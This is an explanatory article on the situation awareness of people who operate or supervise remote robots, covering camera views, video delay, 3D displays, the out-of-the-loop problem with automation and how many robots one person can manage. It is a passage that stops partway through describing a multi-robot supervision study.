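# Keeping track of remote robots: operators' situation awareness with video, 3D views and team displays

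## What does the supervisor of a remote robot need to know?

For a robot's operator, situation awareness means perceiving the relevant things around the robot, understanding what they mean and anticipating what they will do next. This is hard when the robot is out of sight. *Still Not Solved*, Rea and Seo's 2022 review of research on controlling robots from a distance, lists search and rescue, underwater research, work in space and critical repairs among the jobs that people already do this way. In all these jobs the operator depends on an interface, usually a screen with a camera picture, some readings from other sensors and perhaps a map.

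On 24 June 2026 two earthquakes struck northern Venezuela and killed more than 5,000 people. Six days later a team from Carnegie Mellon University began searching collapsed buildings in La Guaira, one of the worst-hit cities, with robots that look and move like snakes and carry a camera at the front. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Snake Robots Support Earthquake Search and Rescue in Venezuela*, a team member drove the robot remotely while rescue workers and civilians looked at the images. The team found no survivors, but its searches helped rescue crews and reassured relatives by establishing that nobody was trapped in the places it had surveyed. Such a finding depends on the operator knowing where the robot has been, because an operator who mistakes one void for another can declare empty a room that the robot never entered.

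The term "situation awareness" came from aviation psychology, where it described a pilot's understanding of tactical flight operations. Drury, Keyes and Yanco, in *LASSOing HRI*, call the 1988 definition by human-factors researcher Mica Endsley the most widely accepted. It has three parts, which researchers call levels 1, 2 and 3: perception of what is present in a given space over a given period, comprehension of what it means, and projection of what state it will soon be in.

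Suppose a snake robot is crawling through the remains of an apartment block. Its operator succeeds at level 1, perception, by noticing a gap at the edge of the picture that is wide enough for the robot to crawl through. The operator fails at this level if a slab has pinned the robot's tail and nothing on the screen shows it, because the camera points forward.

Level 2 is comprehension. For example, an operator sees a strip of blue tile, recognises the bathroom that a neighbour described, and so knows which flat the robot has reached. An operator who sees the tiles clearly can still fail at this level by taking them for a second bathroom when the robot has only circled back to the first.

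Level 3, projection, is anticipating what happens next. For example, an operator sees loose gravel on a slope and stops the robot because they expect another push to send it sliding. Another operator sees the gravel and understands that it is loose, but forgets that commands take half a second to arrive, so the robot goes over the edge before the order to stop reaches it.

Endsley (1995), in *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems*, named attention and working memory as critical limits on how well operators take in and interpret information. An operator who is also steering has little of either to spare, so putting more on the screen may not help. Rea and Seo similarly note that extra sensors do not always help, because people can attend to only so much at once. Designers therefore have to decide which information the operator most needs.

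### Five kinds of awareness

Endsley's definition applies to pilots as well as robot operators, and this breadth makes it harder to test awareness or say exactly what an operator has missed. *Awareness in Human-Robot Interactions* (Drury, Scholtz and Yanco, 2003) divides awareness more finely, drawing on data from an urban search and rescue competition. For one person working with one robot, awareness includes the person's understanding of the robot's location, activities, surroundings and status, and of the overall mission, as well as how certain the person can be about the robot. Certainty matters because an operator who knows that the robot's position on the map may be two metres out is better placed than one who assumes it is exact.

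Most of the examples below come from Drury and colleagues' transcripts of search and rescue workers thinking aloud while they drove robots through a mock disaster site.

| Kind of awareness | What the operator understands | An operator who has it | An operator who lacks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Where the robot is in relation to landmarks | Says "I've been here before. I'm sure", and is right | Reaches a dead end and is "not sure where the heck you are" |
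| Activities | What the robot is doing, and whether that advances its task | Notices that the robot has stopped moving | Drives the robot up a pole and asks, "What did I do? Crash him?" |
| Surroundings | Which obstacles are close enough to matter | Knows that the robot will hit something if it keeps its course | Cannot turn right because of an obstacle, and sees nothing in contact with the robot |
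| Status | The robot's health, its mode, and what it can do in that mode | Knows that a safety mode is holding the robot back | Insists "I know I can fit through that hole" while the safety mode prevents it |
| Overall mission | How far the people and robots together have got with the job | Knows which rooms the team still has to search | Has "lost focus on what I'm supposed to be doing", which is to find victims |

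An operator can have one of these without another. Drury and colleagues point out that someone may be quite aware of where the robot is on a map and still run into obstacles. This is mostly because of the map's scale. A map of a whole floor can clearly show that the robot is in the north corridor, twelve metres from the stairs, but the ten centimetres between the robot's left side and the wall may be thinner on that map than the line that represents the wall. An operator who correctly turns left towards the stairs can then hit the wall. An operator may also steer between obstacles for twenty minutes without knowing which part of the building the robot is in.

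A robot that will not move illustrates the distinction. An operator who has noticed that it is standing still is aware of its activities. If the operator does not know that something is blocking it, they lack awareness of its surroundings. If they see the obstacle but do not know that the robot is in a mode that stops it short of a collision, they lack awareness of its status. The robot looks the same from outside in both cases, but a better display of nearby obstacles would help only the operator who does not know about the obstacle. The other operator needs a clear sign of the current mode.

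The five kinds of awareness describe what the operator understands, and each can fail at any of Endsley's levels, which describe how far that understanding reaches. For example, the robot's battery belongs to status. The operator may not have seen the gauge, or may have read "20 per cent" without realising that the way back takes more than that. The operator may also know that the robot cannot return but not foresee that it will run out of power in the one passage the other robots need.

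### From steering to supervising

How much of each kind of information an operator needs depends on how much of the driving the robot does. In the strict sense, teleoperation means steering a robot directly from a distance, though Rea and Seo, like many researchers, use the word for any degree of remote control. In the earliest form of teleoperation, the operator commanded each motor separately. A person who steers needs constant cues about how far the robot's side is from the door frame, which way the robot is heading, where the camera points relative to that heading, and how long the delay is before a command takes effect.

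In supervisory control, at the far end of the range, a person gives robots goals to carry out on their own, watches the results and steps in when needed. Nielsen, Goodrich and Ricks (2007) recount in *Ecological Interfaces for Improving Mobile Robot Teleoperation* that the engineer Thomas Sheridan used the idea to explain how a human should stay in the loop whatever the robot's level of autonomy.

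Suppose the operator marks the end of a corridor on a map and the robot drives there, keeping clear of the door frame by itself. The operator needs to know which route the robot has planned and whether it is making progress. The operator also has to hear of exceptions, meaning anything the robot cannot deal with or should not decide alone, such as a blocked passage, a failing battery or a shape that might be a person. From minute to minute, the operator needs less awareness of surroundings and more awareness of activities. Drury and colleagues consider awareness of activities especially pertinent when a robot works autonomously, because the person has to judge whether it is doing its part of the mission.

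Many robots fall somewhere between the two. The operator who insisted on fitting through the hole was steering, but the robot slowed and stopped automatically near obstacles. With such robots, the same push on the joystick has different effects in different modes, so not knowing the robot's status does more harm. Some robots also begin actions without a command, and Rea and Seo warn that the operator may be unable to tell whether a movement came from an earlier command or began without one.

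A supervisor still needs some steering cues, because robots sometimes need help. Nielsen and colleagues doubt that anyone could design a robot for every situation, and note that the operator will sometimes know more than the robot does. An operator who takes over needs to know the distance to the door frame at once, in a place that nobody has been watching. Anyone who gives a robot a goal and turns to other work must either stay aware of the robot meanwhile or, as Rea and Seo put it, reacquire that awareness on return, which takes time and effort.

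Robin Murphy, a specialist in rescue robots whom Nielsen and colleagues quote, suggested that more sophisticated navigation alone could cut the time spent on an urban search and rescue mission by no more than 25 per cent. The exact figure deserves little weight, because it is one expert's judgement about one field, made when robots navigated much less well than they do now. The argument behind it is stronger, since somebody still has to work out what a robot has found, and where, even if it finds its own way through the rubble.

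### Feeling present and knowing the situation

Video telepresence gives a distant operator a sense of the remote place through live images from the robot's cameras. In La Guaira, the snake robot's camera served this purpose.

Researchers disagree about what "telepresence" requires. Sheridan's definition requires the operator to feel physically present at the remote site. Nielsen and colleagues drop that condition and use the word to mean understanding an environment in which one is not physically present, which is very close to situation awareness. The distinction is useful because an operator can have the feeling or the understanding without the other. An operator wearing a headset with a sharp picture that follows every head movement may flinch when a beam swings past but not know which floor the robot is on. A colleague with a plain floor plan and a battery gauge doesn't feel present in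 the building, but can tell where the robot is and whether it has enough power to get out.

Many people in the field believe that more telepresence improves performance. Nielsen and colleagues object that the usual definitions concentrate on how accurately a display presents the remote place, when the operator needs effective cues for acting in it. A screen may show accurate video in one window and an accurate map in another, but the operator still has to fit the two together. Nielsen and colleagues prefer the view of Pavel Zahorik and Rick Jenison that "presence is tantamount to successfully supported action in the environment". By that standard, a crude drawing is better than a beautiful picture if it helps people steer better. Vivid pictures are still useful when a rescuer has to recognise a hand under a layer of dust, because the hand may appear only in the camera image.

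### Views from inside and from outside

An egocentric view is a view from the robot's own position, such as the image from a camera on its front. An exocentric view is a view from outside that shows the robot in its surroundings. According to Rea and Seo, egocentric cameras provide better detail, while exocentric cameras give a better sense of where the robot is in its environment.

Inside a collapsed building there is rarely anywhere to put a second camera, but a computer can create an outside view by drawing a model of the robot within a model of its surroundings, built from the robot's sensor measurements. The interface that Nielsen and colleagues describe normally places the viewpoint a short distance above and behind the robot, as in a driving game, so that part of the map is visible on every side. The slab on the snake robot's tail could appear in such a view only if a sensor had measured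 it, because the model can show only what the sensors have measured.

A map is a flat, scaled outside view from directly overhead. It helps the supervisor judge location and see which areas remain to be searched, but it omits most information about height, including whether the robot could climb over an obstacle ahead. One screen can combine these views. Drury and colleagues describe an interface in which the operator could switch between a robot-centred view and an elevated view of a 3D map, while a small overhead map stayed in the corner.

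Operators who have only the robot's own view must work out how it fits the building, and they often get help. Burke (2004), in *Moonlight in Miami*, studied a disaster-response training exercise in which five operators turned to teammates when they had trouble building or maintaining situation awareness. They talked mainly about search strategy and how the camera view related to what they already knew. Burke concluded that robot-assisted search is a task for a team rather than one person. Situation awareness is hard to maintain partly because of the keyhole effect, the loss of context from seeing a place only through a narrow, moving camera view.

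## Why does a live camera view leave operators disoriented?

Suppose a robot has a fixed camera on its front that covers 60 degrees from left to right. The operator sees a sixth of the 360-degree horizon, and nothing beside or behind the robot. Three metres ahead of the robot, the picture shows a strip about 3.5 metres wide (2 × 3 m × tan 30°). One metre ahead, the strip is less than 1.2 metres wide.

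A person standing where the robot is could glance over one shoulder and see within a second what was there. The operator has to turn the camera, or the entire robot, and then remember what the earlier picture showed. This is the keyhole effect, and people who handle robots in the field often call the view that causes it a "soda straw", according to *Overcoming the Keyhole in Human-Robot Coordination* (Voshell, Woods and Phillips, 2005). Researchers had already studied the effect on computer screens, where someone browsing a very large collection of data sees only a small part of it at a time.

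Video makes people worse at keeping their bearings even when they have nothing to steer around. *Human-Robot Interface*, a review for the US Army (Chen, Haas and colleagues, 2006), describes an experiment by Darken, Kempster and Peterson that compared people viewing a place remotely with people walking through it. The remote viewers were worse at staying oriented and at identifying objects.

### What falls outside the picture

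A post half a metre to one side of the camera's path leaves a 60-degree view while it is still almost 0.9 metres ahead. A robot one metre long, moving at 1 m/s, then takes nearly two seconds to clear it. If the operator starts turning in that time, the side of the robot can hit the post that was on the screen a moment earlier.

Sándor, Cross and Chang's *Human-Robot Interaction*, a short summary of research at NASA, links the keyhole effect to more collisions, missed features of the surroundings and slower driving. An operator can trade one of these problems for another, for example by stopping every few metres to look around, which reduces collisions but covers less ground.

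The cause of a problem can also lie outside the camera's view. During the 2001 search of the World Trade Center site, one robot got stuck on a metal rod, and its operator could not tell from the video what had stopped it. If the rod was underneath the robot, a sharper picture from the same camera would not have helped.

Operators have to remember whatever has left the picture, and people do this badly. Chen and colleagues point to research on "change blindness", in which people miss changes between one view and the next because they took in too little of the first view to compare the two. An operator who checks a room on the left, turns to look right and then turns back may mistake the next doorway for the one already checked and leave a room unsearched. Each switch between cameras makes remembering harder, because the operator must work out how the new view relates to the old one, and watching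 feeds from several robots at once makes it harder still.

A camera that swivels lets the operator look around without turning the robot, but the operator can mistake the camera's direction for the robot's. For example, the camera may point 30 degrees to the left while the operator believes it points straight ahead. If a doorway appears in the middle of the picture, the operator pushes the joystick forward to reach it. After three metres, the robot is 1.5 metres to the right of the intended line.

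Yanco and Drury report in *Rescuing Interfaces* that one team's robot at a 2002 robot rescue competition drove for several minutes with its camera off-centre, and nothing on the operator's screen showed this. By the next year's competition, the team had added indicators for the camera's direction and zoom.

### Size, distance and slope

Turning the camera helps operators see what is outside the picture, but it helps much less with objects that are in view but hard to interpret. *Envisioning human-robot coordination in future operations* (Woods, Tittle and colleagues, 2004) includes "ambiguities in remote perception" among the problems designers must solve before people and robots can work well together. Tittle, Roesler and Woods had already called this the remote perception problem in the title of a 2002 paper.

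People in a room see it from a familiar height, and they control and feel their own movement. Their view changes with every step, which helps them judge distances. A remote operator sees the view change without feeling any motion, and the camera may not be at human eye level. Chen and colleagues, summarising the work of Woods, Tittle and their co-authors, explain that this separates perception from the physical surroundings. Operators then find it hard to see whether, for example, the robot could fit through a gap or get over a step.

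A live camera view can make it hard to judge size. A hole 60 centimetres wide and two metres away fills as much of the picture as a hole 30 centimetres wide and one metre away. In a furnished room, the operator could tell which it was by comparing the hole with a chair or a door handle. Rubble contains few intact objects of a known size, and rescue-robot operators have sometimes been unable to tell how big a clearing was or whether the robot could climb over an obstacle. An operator who misjudges the size of a hole may wedge the robot in it, or turn back and leave a void unsearched.

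Depth is also hard to judge, because a single camera flattens a three-dimensional scene onto a screen, and a low camera makes this worse. The stretch of floor between three and six metres away spans about 13 degrees of the vertical view from an adult's eye height of 1.6 metres, but less than 2 degrees from a camera 20 centimetres above the floor. A hole that would be obvious to someone standing there becomes a thin dark line on the screen. Two obstacles with a metre of clear floor between them may look as if they touch.

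A camera fixed to the robot's body tilts with it. If the picture contains no horizon or upright wall, evenly sloping ground can look level. This seems to have contributed to accidents at Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico, where operators did not realise that their remotely driven vehicles were on a slope until they rolled over. Wang, Lewis and Hughes, whose work Chen and colleagues review, tried a display that keeps the view level with gravity, so that the robot appears to tilt rather than the world. Operators who used it knew more about the robot's tilt, chose flatter and more direct routes, and finished sooner. The researchers cautioned that the advantage may be limited to confusing terrain and stressful work.

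### Pictures that come too seldom or too late

When video refreshes only once or twice a second, operators find it harder to judge the robot's speed and may brake at the wrong moment. A robot moving at 1 m/s travels half a metre between pictures at two pictures a second, compared with 10 centimetres at ten pictures a second. One team at the 2002 rescue competition drove its largest robot with video this slow.

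Raising the video frame rate stops helping beyond a fairly clear point. French, Ghirardelli and Swoboda had people drive a ground robot at 2, 4, 8 and 16 frames per second. At low rates the drivers took longer and felt a heavier workload, but the researchers found no significant differences in navigation errors, targets identified or situation awareness. They recommended at least eight frames per second. Another experiment in Chen and colleagues' review found no loss of driving performance when the rate fell from 30 frames per second to 7.5. Low frame rates are more of a problem for fine handling. Massimino and Sheridan found that remote work suffered at five or six frames per second and became almost impossible below three.

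On a link of fixed capacity, a higher frame rate also means fewer pixels or fewer shades of grey in each picture. A designer who wants smooth motion for the driver may therefore give the searcher a blurrier picture, in which a hand is harder to recognise.

Delay causes a different problem, because even a perfect picture shows the scene as it was a moment earlier. If half a second passes between an object appearing in front of the camera and the operator's command reaching the motors, not counting the operator's reaction time, a robot moving at 1 m/s travels half a metre before the command arrives. It will hit a child's bicycle that comes into view 40 centimetres ahead, however alert the operator is.

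Much shorter delays also measurably worsen performance. Drivers in a simulator controlled their vehicle significantly worse with a delay of 170 milliseconds. When MacKenzie and Ware raised the delay from about 8 to 225 milliseconds in a test of moving to a target on a screen, movements took 64% longer and errors rose by 214%. The effect depends on the task, though. Lane and colleagues found no loss in a three-dimensional tracking task until the delay passed one second, but inserting and extracting an object took longer at half a second.

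Once the delay exceeds about a second, operators generally stop steering continuously. They move the robot a little, wait for the video to show the result, and move again. An unpredictable delay can be worse than a longer constant one, because the operator cannot learn to allow for it and tends to oversteer or repeat commands already on their way. Some 3D displays draw the robot where the latest commands should have taken it, and researchers have compared these with video under delay.

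### How much effort goes into getting one's bearings

Burke's study of the disaster-response exercise in Miami gives an idea of how much disorientation hinders operators in near-real conditions. The robots searched a mock-up of a collapsed building during a 16-hour drill. Five operators took a turn, and their runs produced about 66 minutes of video from the robots, or a little over 13 minutes each. Burke sorted 272 operator statements by topic.

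Of the operators' statements, 54% concerned basic awareness, at Endsley's levels of perception and comprehension. This included 38% about the robot's own condition and situation, 13% about the state of the environment, and 3% about information already gathered. Another 21% concerned navigation, and 16% concerned search strategy. These operators talked about the robot almost three times as often as about the environment, even though the purpose of a search is to learn about the building and who is in it.

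The robots stood still for 49% of the time, which Burke noticed was close to the share of these statements. This doesn't show that the operators stopped to work out where they were, because Burke had not yet examined whether the statements and the stops coincided. A robot may also stand still while its operator studies a possible victim or waits for advice. Nor does the share of statements measure how long operators were confused, since a confused operator may talk a lot or fall silent. The operators were also tired, which probably made their disorientation worse. But an earlier study at the World Trade Center, where the average run lasted only six or seven minutes, had found the same difficulty Burke saw in matching the robot's view to what operators expected of the search.

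Operators with better awareness talked to their teammates more about search strategy. The conversation may have helped them understand the situation, or perhaps only those who already understood it had attention left for strategy, but five operators are too few to tell.

In *Where am I?*, Yanco and Drury (2004) studied this question through usability tests of rescue robots. Drury and colleagues later reported that operators spent an average of 30% of their time doing nothing but gaining or regaining awareness, even in an urgent search. This is consistent with Burke's 54%, because the 30% counts only time when other work stopped, whereas Burke's operators could talk about the robot's situation while driving it. Yanco and Drury also found that operators developed different strategies for staying aware, so the average may describe few of them well.

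Both studies are more than twenty years old. Cameras and links have improved so much since then that neither percentage is a good estimate for a robot bought today.

### How far does better video go?

#### Wider views and more cameras

A wider lens can fix a narrow view. According to Chen and colleagues, wide views are especially useful for turning and for finding a way through unfamiliar terrain, and one experiment found that they helped people rotate a scene mentally and plan on a map. But wide views also compress the scene, so drivers overestimate their speed and usually slow down, and they can cause motion sickness.

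Widening the view also reduces detail unless the camera has more pixels. A picture 1,920 pixels wide has 32 pixels per degree when it covers 60 degrees, but fewer than 11 when it covers 180. A hand 10 centimetres wide and three metres away would shrink from about 60 pixels across to about 20. This makes the victim harder to recognise, even though the wider view helps the driver avoid the wall.

Using more than one camera avoids that trade-off. One can show part of the robot's body, so that the operator sees the robot's edge next to the door frame. Another can look around while the first keeps facing forward. Hughes and Lewis, in *Robotic Camera Control for Remote Exploration*, tested the value of a camera that turns independently of the robot. Their 65 participants drove a simulated rescue robot through a warehouse and a canyon, looking for red cubes and reading the letter on each. One group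 had a camera fixed to the front of the robot. To look at a cube from the side, they had to stop, pivot the whole robot, and pivot back before moving on. A second group had a camera they could turn separately, and a third had one of each.

Participants who could turn a camera found more cubes in both places. The evidence for this is somewhat weak, because three of the four comparisons are significant only on a one-sided test, which assumes in advance that the new camera can only help. Adding the fixed camera to the movable one made no significant difference to the search, and neither did an on-screen compass that showed the directions of both robot and camera. The compass may still prevent the kind of mistake made at the rescue competition.

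Operators must also control each extra camera. Lin, Unni Krishnan and Li (2022) warn in *Perception-Motion Coupling in Active Telepresence* that choosing and steering several cameras can be as difficult as the delicate remote handling the cameras are meant to support.

#### Stereo

Stereo video addresses the loss of depth by giving each eye a slightly different picture. Scribner and Gombash found that it reduced the number of obstacles people hit while driving remotely. In other experiments covered in Chen and colleagues' review, Green, Dougherty and Savacool found no benefit for handling a ship's crane, and Draper, Handel and Hood found a benefit only for harder tasks and inexperienced people. Operators often learn to judge depth from shadows, overlap and perspective, and stereo then adds little. They still tend to prefer it, though it can increase motion sickness and stress.

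#### Cameras that follow the operator's head

If steering the camera is part of the problem, a headset can reduce that work by making the camera follow the operator's head. Zaman, ElSayed and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Effects of Locomotion and Viewpoint Control on Immersive Robot Telepresence for Navigation*. Seventeen people guided a four-legged robot through a foam-walled maze measuring 4.2 by 9 metres and photographed the circles on its walls, ignoring the triangles.

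The robot had two stereo cameras, one that always faced the same way as its body and one that could turn and tilt. Participants pressed a button to choose which picture filled the headset. They drove either with a joystick or by walking on a treadmill that keeps a person in the middle whichever way they walk. They turned the movable camera either with a joystick or with their heads. Everyone tried each of the four combinations three times, for 204 runs in total. After each run, they rated their workload on the NASA-TLX, a six-scale questionnaire.

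| Driving | Turning the camera | Time to finish | Wall contacts | Time touching walls | Workload (1–10) | Camera switches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joystick | Joystick | 258 s | 6.1 | 19.5 s | 4.3 | 6.4 |
| Joystick | Head | 178 s | 2.8 | 11.6 s | 3.8 | 1.6 |
| Treadmill | Joystick | 282 s | 5.1 | 23.9 s | 4.6 | 7.5 |
| Treadmill | Head | 214 s | 5.0 | 14.2 s | 4.1 | 1.9 |

The numbers are estimated averages per run. With joystick driving, head guidance cut the time by almost a third and the number of wall contacts by more than half. With the treadmill, it cut the time by about a quarter and shortened the wall contacts, but hardly changed their number. Workload fell with both, but only by about half a point on a ten-point scale.

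Part of the benefit of head guidance may come from switching cameras less. People who turned the movable camera with a joystick kept going back to the fixed one, using both in at least 90% of runs. With head guidance, people stayed with the movable camera for more than 80% of the run. When Zaman and colleagues adjusted statistically for these habits, the differences between the four arrangements shrank by 32% for time and 58% for the duration of wall contact. They did not assign the habits, so this cannot prove that switching less caused the improvement.

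The all-joystick arrangement was also at a disadvantage because driving and looking used the same joysticks, so participants had to press a button to switch between them. A better layout might have narrowed the gap but probably would not have closed it, because people on the treadmill did not have this problem and were still 68 seconds slower when they turned the camera with a joystick.

People rated their feeling of presence in the maze highest when they walked on the treadmill with a head-guided camera, slightly higher than when they drove with a joystick and the same camera. But walking took 36 seconds longer and led to more wall contacts.

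In all four groups of runs, participants steered by live video alone. Zaman and colleagues had a digital copy of the maze, aligned with the real one, but they used it to record collisions and monitor safety. The experiment therefore cannot show whether head-guided video is better or worse than a navigable 3D map. It also did not test awareness directly, for instance by asking people to point back to the entrance. Participants photographed about 99% of the circles with every arrangement, so the search was too easy to reveal differences between the arrangements. Operators would have much more to remember in a collapsed hotel than in a nine-metre maze. A camera that follows the head makes the narrow view easier to aim, but it keeps no record of where it has already pointed.

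### Is the network still to blame?

Varga and Haidegger argued in *Teleoperation Bottlenecks* (2026) that the operator and the interface now limit most remote work more than the network does. They put the delay at more than 300 milliseconds on older 3G mobile networks and at 10 to 50 on 5G. They estimated that remote surgery can tolerate a delay of up to 300 milliseconds and care robots about 500, so a good 5G link is well within both limits. Once the delay is that short, they expected better displays, training and shared control to achieve more than a faster connection.

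Varga and Haidegger's own experiment adds little to the case. Five people used a surgical research robot to guide a loop along a bent wire without touching it, over a link with less than 20 milliseconds of round-trip delay. Performance varied strongly with experience. Feeling the forces on the loop generally helped experienced people, while novices found it an extra burden. Varga and Haidegger report these as observations, without measuring workload, and they did not test the effect of a worse connection. They rely on Rea and Seo's review for the claim that poor awareness remains the main limit, though their text mistakenly credits the review to "Rakita et al."

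They also go too far in suggesting that cutting delay below about 40 milliseconds brings no direct perceptual benefit for many tasks. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment in which people in virtual environments noticed delays of 10 to 20 milliseconds. People can notice a delay without performing worse, but delays this short could matter for a camera meant to follow the operator's head.

The broader argument is still persuasive where the connection is good. A faster link delivers more pictures, sooner and in finer detail, but it doesn't show what is behind the robot, raise a low camera, or help the operator remember which doorway the robot has already passed. Zaman and colleagues offer better evidence for this than the surgical experiment does. Their robot acknowledged commands in about 9 milliseconds, with little difference between arrangements, yet average run times ranged from 178 to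 282 seconds depending on how people drove and looked around.

Varga and Haidegger limit their claim to networks under favourable conditions, which disaster sites rarely offer. Carlson and Murphy reviewed ten studies of ground robots in search and rescue and military use, and found that common causes of failure included short wireless range and too little bandwidth for video. Communication was worst where the robot was out of the operator's line of sight. Those robots are old now, but concrete still blocks radio signals, and an earthquake can bring down mobile masts.

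## Why does awareness fall when robots run themselves, or when there are many of them?

A robot that drives itself spares the operator from steering through a narrow camera view and can keep going for a while if the radio link fails, but it also gives the operator less reason to follow what is happening. When the robot meets something it cannot handle, an operator who has only been overseeing it often takes over more slowly, or less well, than one who has been driving. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem.

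### How an operator falls out of the loop

An operator who steers an inspection robot through a chemical plant has to look for each junction, compare it with the plan, predict what lies round the corner and choose a direction. If the robot chooses, the junction still appears on the screen, but the operator has nothing to decide. People generally remember what they have worked out better than what they have only seen, so ten minutes later the operator may not know whether the robot turned left or right at the pump room.

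Operators also find it hard to keep watching when nothing goes wrong for a long time. If the robot needs help once in three hours, nearly all the pictures require no response, and the operator may be thinking about something else when one appears that does.

Operators' trust in the robot grows over the same three hours. This is partly sensible, because checking a robot that is nearly always right as often as one that is usually wrong would waste effort. But a good record only shows that the robot is reliable in the conditions it has already met, and sensors that have detected every brick wall can still miss a transparent one. Wong and Seet (2017), in *Workload, awareness and automation in multiple-robot supervision*, describe how a robot at a rescue competition failed to detect a Plexiglass panel. Its supervisor, who did not know the panel was there, commanded the robot to charge through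 it.

Operators can also lose track of which mode the machine is in. Endsley gives the example of an Airbus A320 that crashed on its approach to Strasbourg in 1992, possibly because the crew entered a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute when they meant a descent angle of 3.3 degrees. At an approach speed of 140 knots, that angle gives a descent rate of about 800 feet per minute, a quarter of the rate they may have entered. A robot's operator could make the same kind of mistake by typing "2" to move the robot two metres while the box is set to metres per second.

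Low awareness matters most when something goes wrong. If the inspection robot stops at a flooded passage, its operator has to work out what stopped it, where it is and how to get it back. Someone who had been driving would already know most of this. In *Managing workload in human–robot interaction*, Prewett, Johnson and colleagues (2010) expected automation to reduce what people have to do more than what they have to perceive. A robot that drives itself needs fewer commands, but its operator still has to watch the screen to know what is going on.

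### Does more automation always reduce awareness?

In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that uses stored knowledge to make or recommend decisions. They varied how much control people kept and measured how quickly people made decisions after the system failed. Low awareness went with slower decisions, and how much awareness people lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept. They concluded that the most likely cause of the lost awareness was the shift from active to passive processing.

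A 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments, including this one, that compared at least two degrees of automation. The degree is higher when the automation carries out later stages of a task or has more authority. For example, software on the inspection robot might only filter the gas readings, or it might also work out where a leak probably is, choose a valve to close, and close it. When choosing the valve, the software has more authority if it goes ahead unless the operator objects than if it offers the operator several options, and more still if it goes ahead without asking.

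Onnasch and colleagues ranked the systems in each experiment by degree of automation and ranked the results by which differences were statistically significant. They then calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of +1 means that the result rose with every step up in automation, −1 means that it fell with every step, and 0 means that there was no consistent relationship.

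| Result | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after people had to take over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation usually helped while it worked but tended to hurt when people had to take over. The evidence on awareness is weaker, and the average effect is only just statistically significant. Awareness fell with more automation in five of the 11 experiments, did not change in four, and rose in two. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), by Endsley and Kaber, was one of the two where it rose, and two of the four with no change concerned drones. Endsley and Kiris had found a much stronger relationship than the average, with correlations of −0.84 for both awareness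 and taking over. The researchers also counted some errors, such as following wrong advice from the automation, as signs of poor awareness, although people can make such errors for other reasons.

The harm seemed greatest when the automation went beyond analysing information and chose what to do. Among the six experiments that crossed this boundary, the correlation for taking over was −0.90, but only two of them had tested what happened when people took over, so the exact figure deserves little weight. The pattern fits the passive-processing explanation, because people who still have to choose must understand their options. If the operator may have to take over at short notice, this is a reason to let the robot locate the leak but leave the choice of valve to the operator.

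Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that findings like these can predict how people will perform in complex real work, because they think complex systems differ in kind from simple ones. Most of the 18 experiments used students, which adds to the doubt. The meta-analysis *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes earlier findings on partly self-driving cars as mixed. Some studies found that drivers looked away from the road much more with the automation on. Some found that automation left drivers with an unsuitable workload, while others found about the same workload as in manual driving.

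There is therefore a better case for saying that people who have handed over decisions tend to do worse when they suddenly have to make them again. Saying that every step up in automation reduces awareness would be too strong.

### Dividing attention among several robots

A supervisor with several robots is out of the loop with most of them at any moment, however closely they watch one. Wong and Seet point out that the supervisor has to divide limited attention among the robots and regain awareness each time they switch robots.

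Workload also rises with the number of robots, though the number at which it becomes a problem depends on the task. In a study by Adams that Wong and Seet review, people used one, two or four robots to transport materials, and workload was significantly higher with four. Trouvain and Wolf had people inspect areas of a map with two, four or eight robots, and found a significant rise with eight. Wong and Seet expect workload to grow especially fast if the supervisor also has to coordinate the robots, for example to keep two from meeting head-on in a narrow passage.

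Overloaded supervisors may settle for the first plan that looks workable, or drop some tasks. Dropping the least important tasks can be a good strategy, but people under pressure sometimes neglect important ones too. In a search, operators with poor awareness can miss victims. Wong and Seet cite Burke and Murphy's finding that operators with good awareness were nine times more likely to spot victims.

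### How many robots can one person keep busy?

Neglect time (NT) is how long a robot works acceptably unattended. Interaction time (IT) is how long it then needs the operator before the operator can leave it again. These two times give an estimate of fan-out, the number of robots one person can keep usefully busy:

fan-out = NT/IT + 1

NT/IT is the number of other robots the operator can help while one robot works alone, and the added 1 is that robot. If a robot can work alone for 60 seconds and then needs 15 seconds of help, the operator can help four others in the meantime, so the fan-out is 60/15 + 1 = 5.

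Now suppose the operator needs 10 seconds at each switch to regain awareness before starting to help. Each visit then takes 25 seconds, and the fan-out drops to 60/25 + 1 = 3.4. The operator can manage three robots with a little time to spare, or four if the robots sometimes wait. Adding a fifth achieves nothing, because the operator can still help only one robot every 25 seconds, and each visit keeps a robot running for only another 60 seconds.

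A better display can therefore help as much as a better robot. If the display cuts the time needed to regain awareness from 10 seconds to 5, fan-out rises to 60/20 + 1 = 4. With the old display, the robots would have to work alone for 75 seconds to reach the same fan-out.

The formula holds only under generous assumptions. All the robots must need help equally often and for equally long, and each must need it just as the operator finishes with another. The operator must always know which robot to turn to, make no mistakes and have nothing else to do. The robots must also stay out of each other's way.

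Neglect time depends on the surroundings. A robot that can drive down an empty corridor for ten minutes without help may need help every 20 seconds in rubble. A robot that waits too long may also become harder to help, for example because it has run low on power or the passage behind it has flooded.

Requests for help are also rarely evenly spaced. In the first example, each of the five robots needs the operator for 15 seconds out of every 75, or a fifth of the time. If their needs arose independently, two or more robots would need help at the same moment about 26% of the time, even before counting the delays this causes. Overlap is more likely when the needs have a common cause. If smoke fills the building and all five robots stop at once, the last one waits 60 seconds for help, or 100 seconds if each switch between robots takes 10 seconds.

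*Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control* (Crandall, Cummings and colleagues, 2010) shows how a team can fall short even when the robots navigate on their own. Sixteen people supervised teams of two, four, six and eight simulated robots, which had eight minutes to collect 22 objects from a building with an unknown layout. The participants sent each robot to an object or an exit, and could change its route. To pick up an object, they had to find a particular city on a map, which stood in for searching a camera picture. They scored a point for each object collected and lost one for each robot still inside when time ran out.

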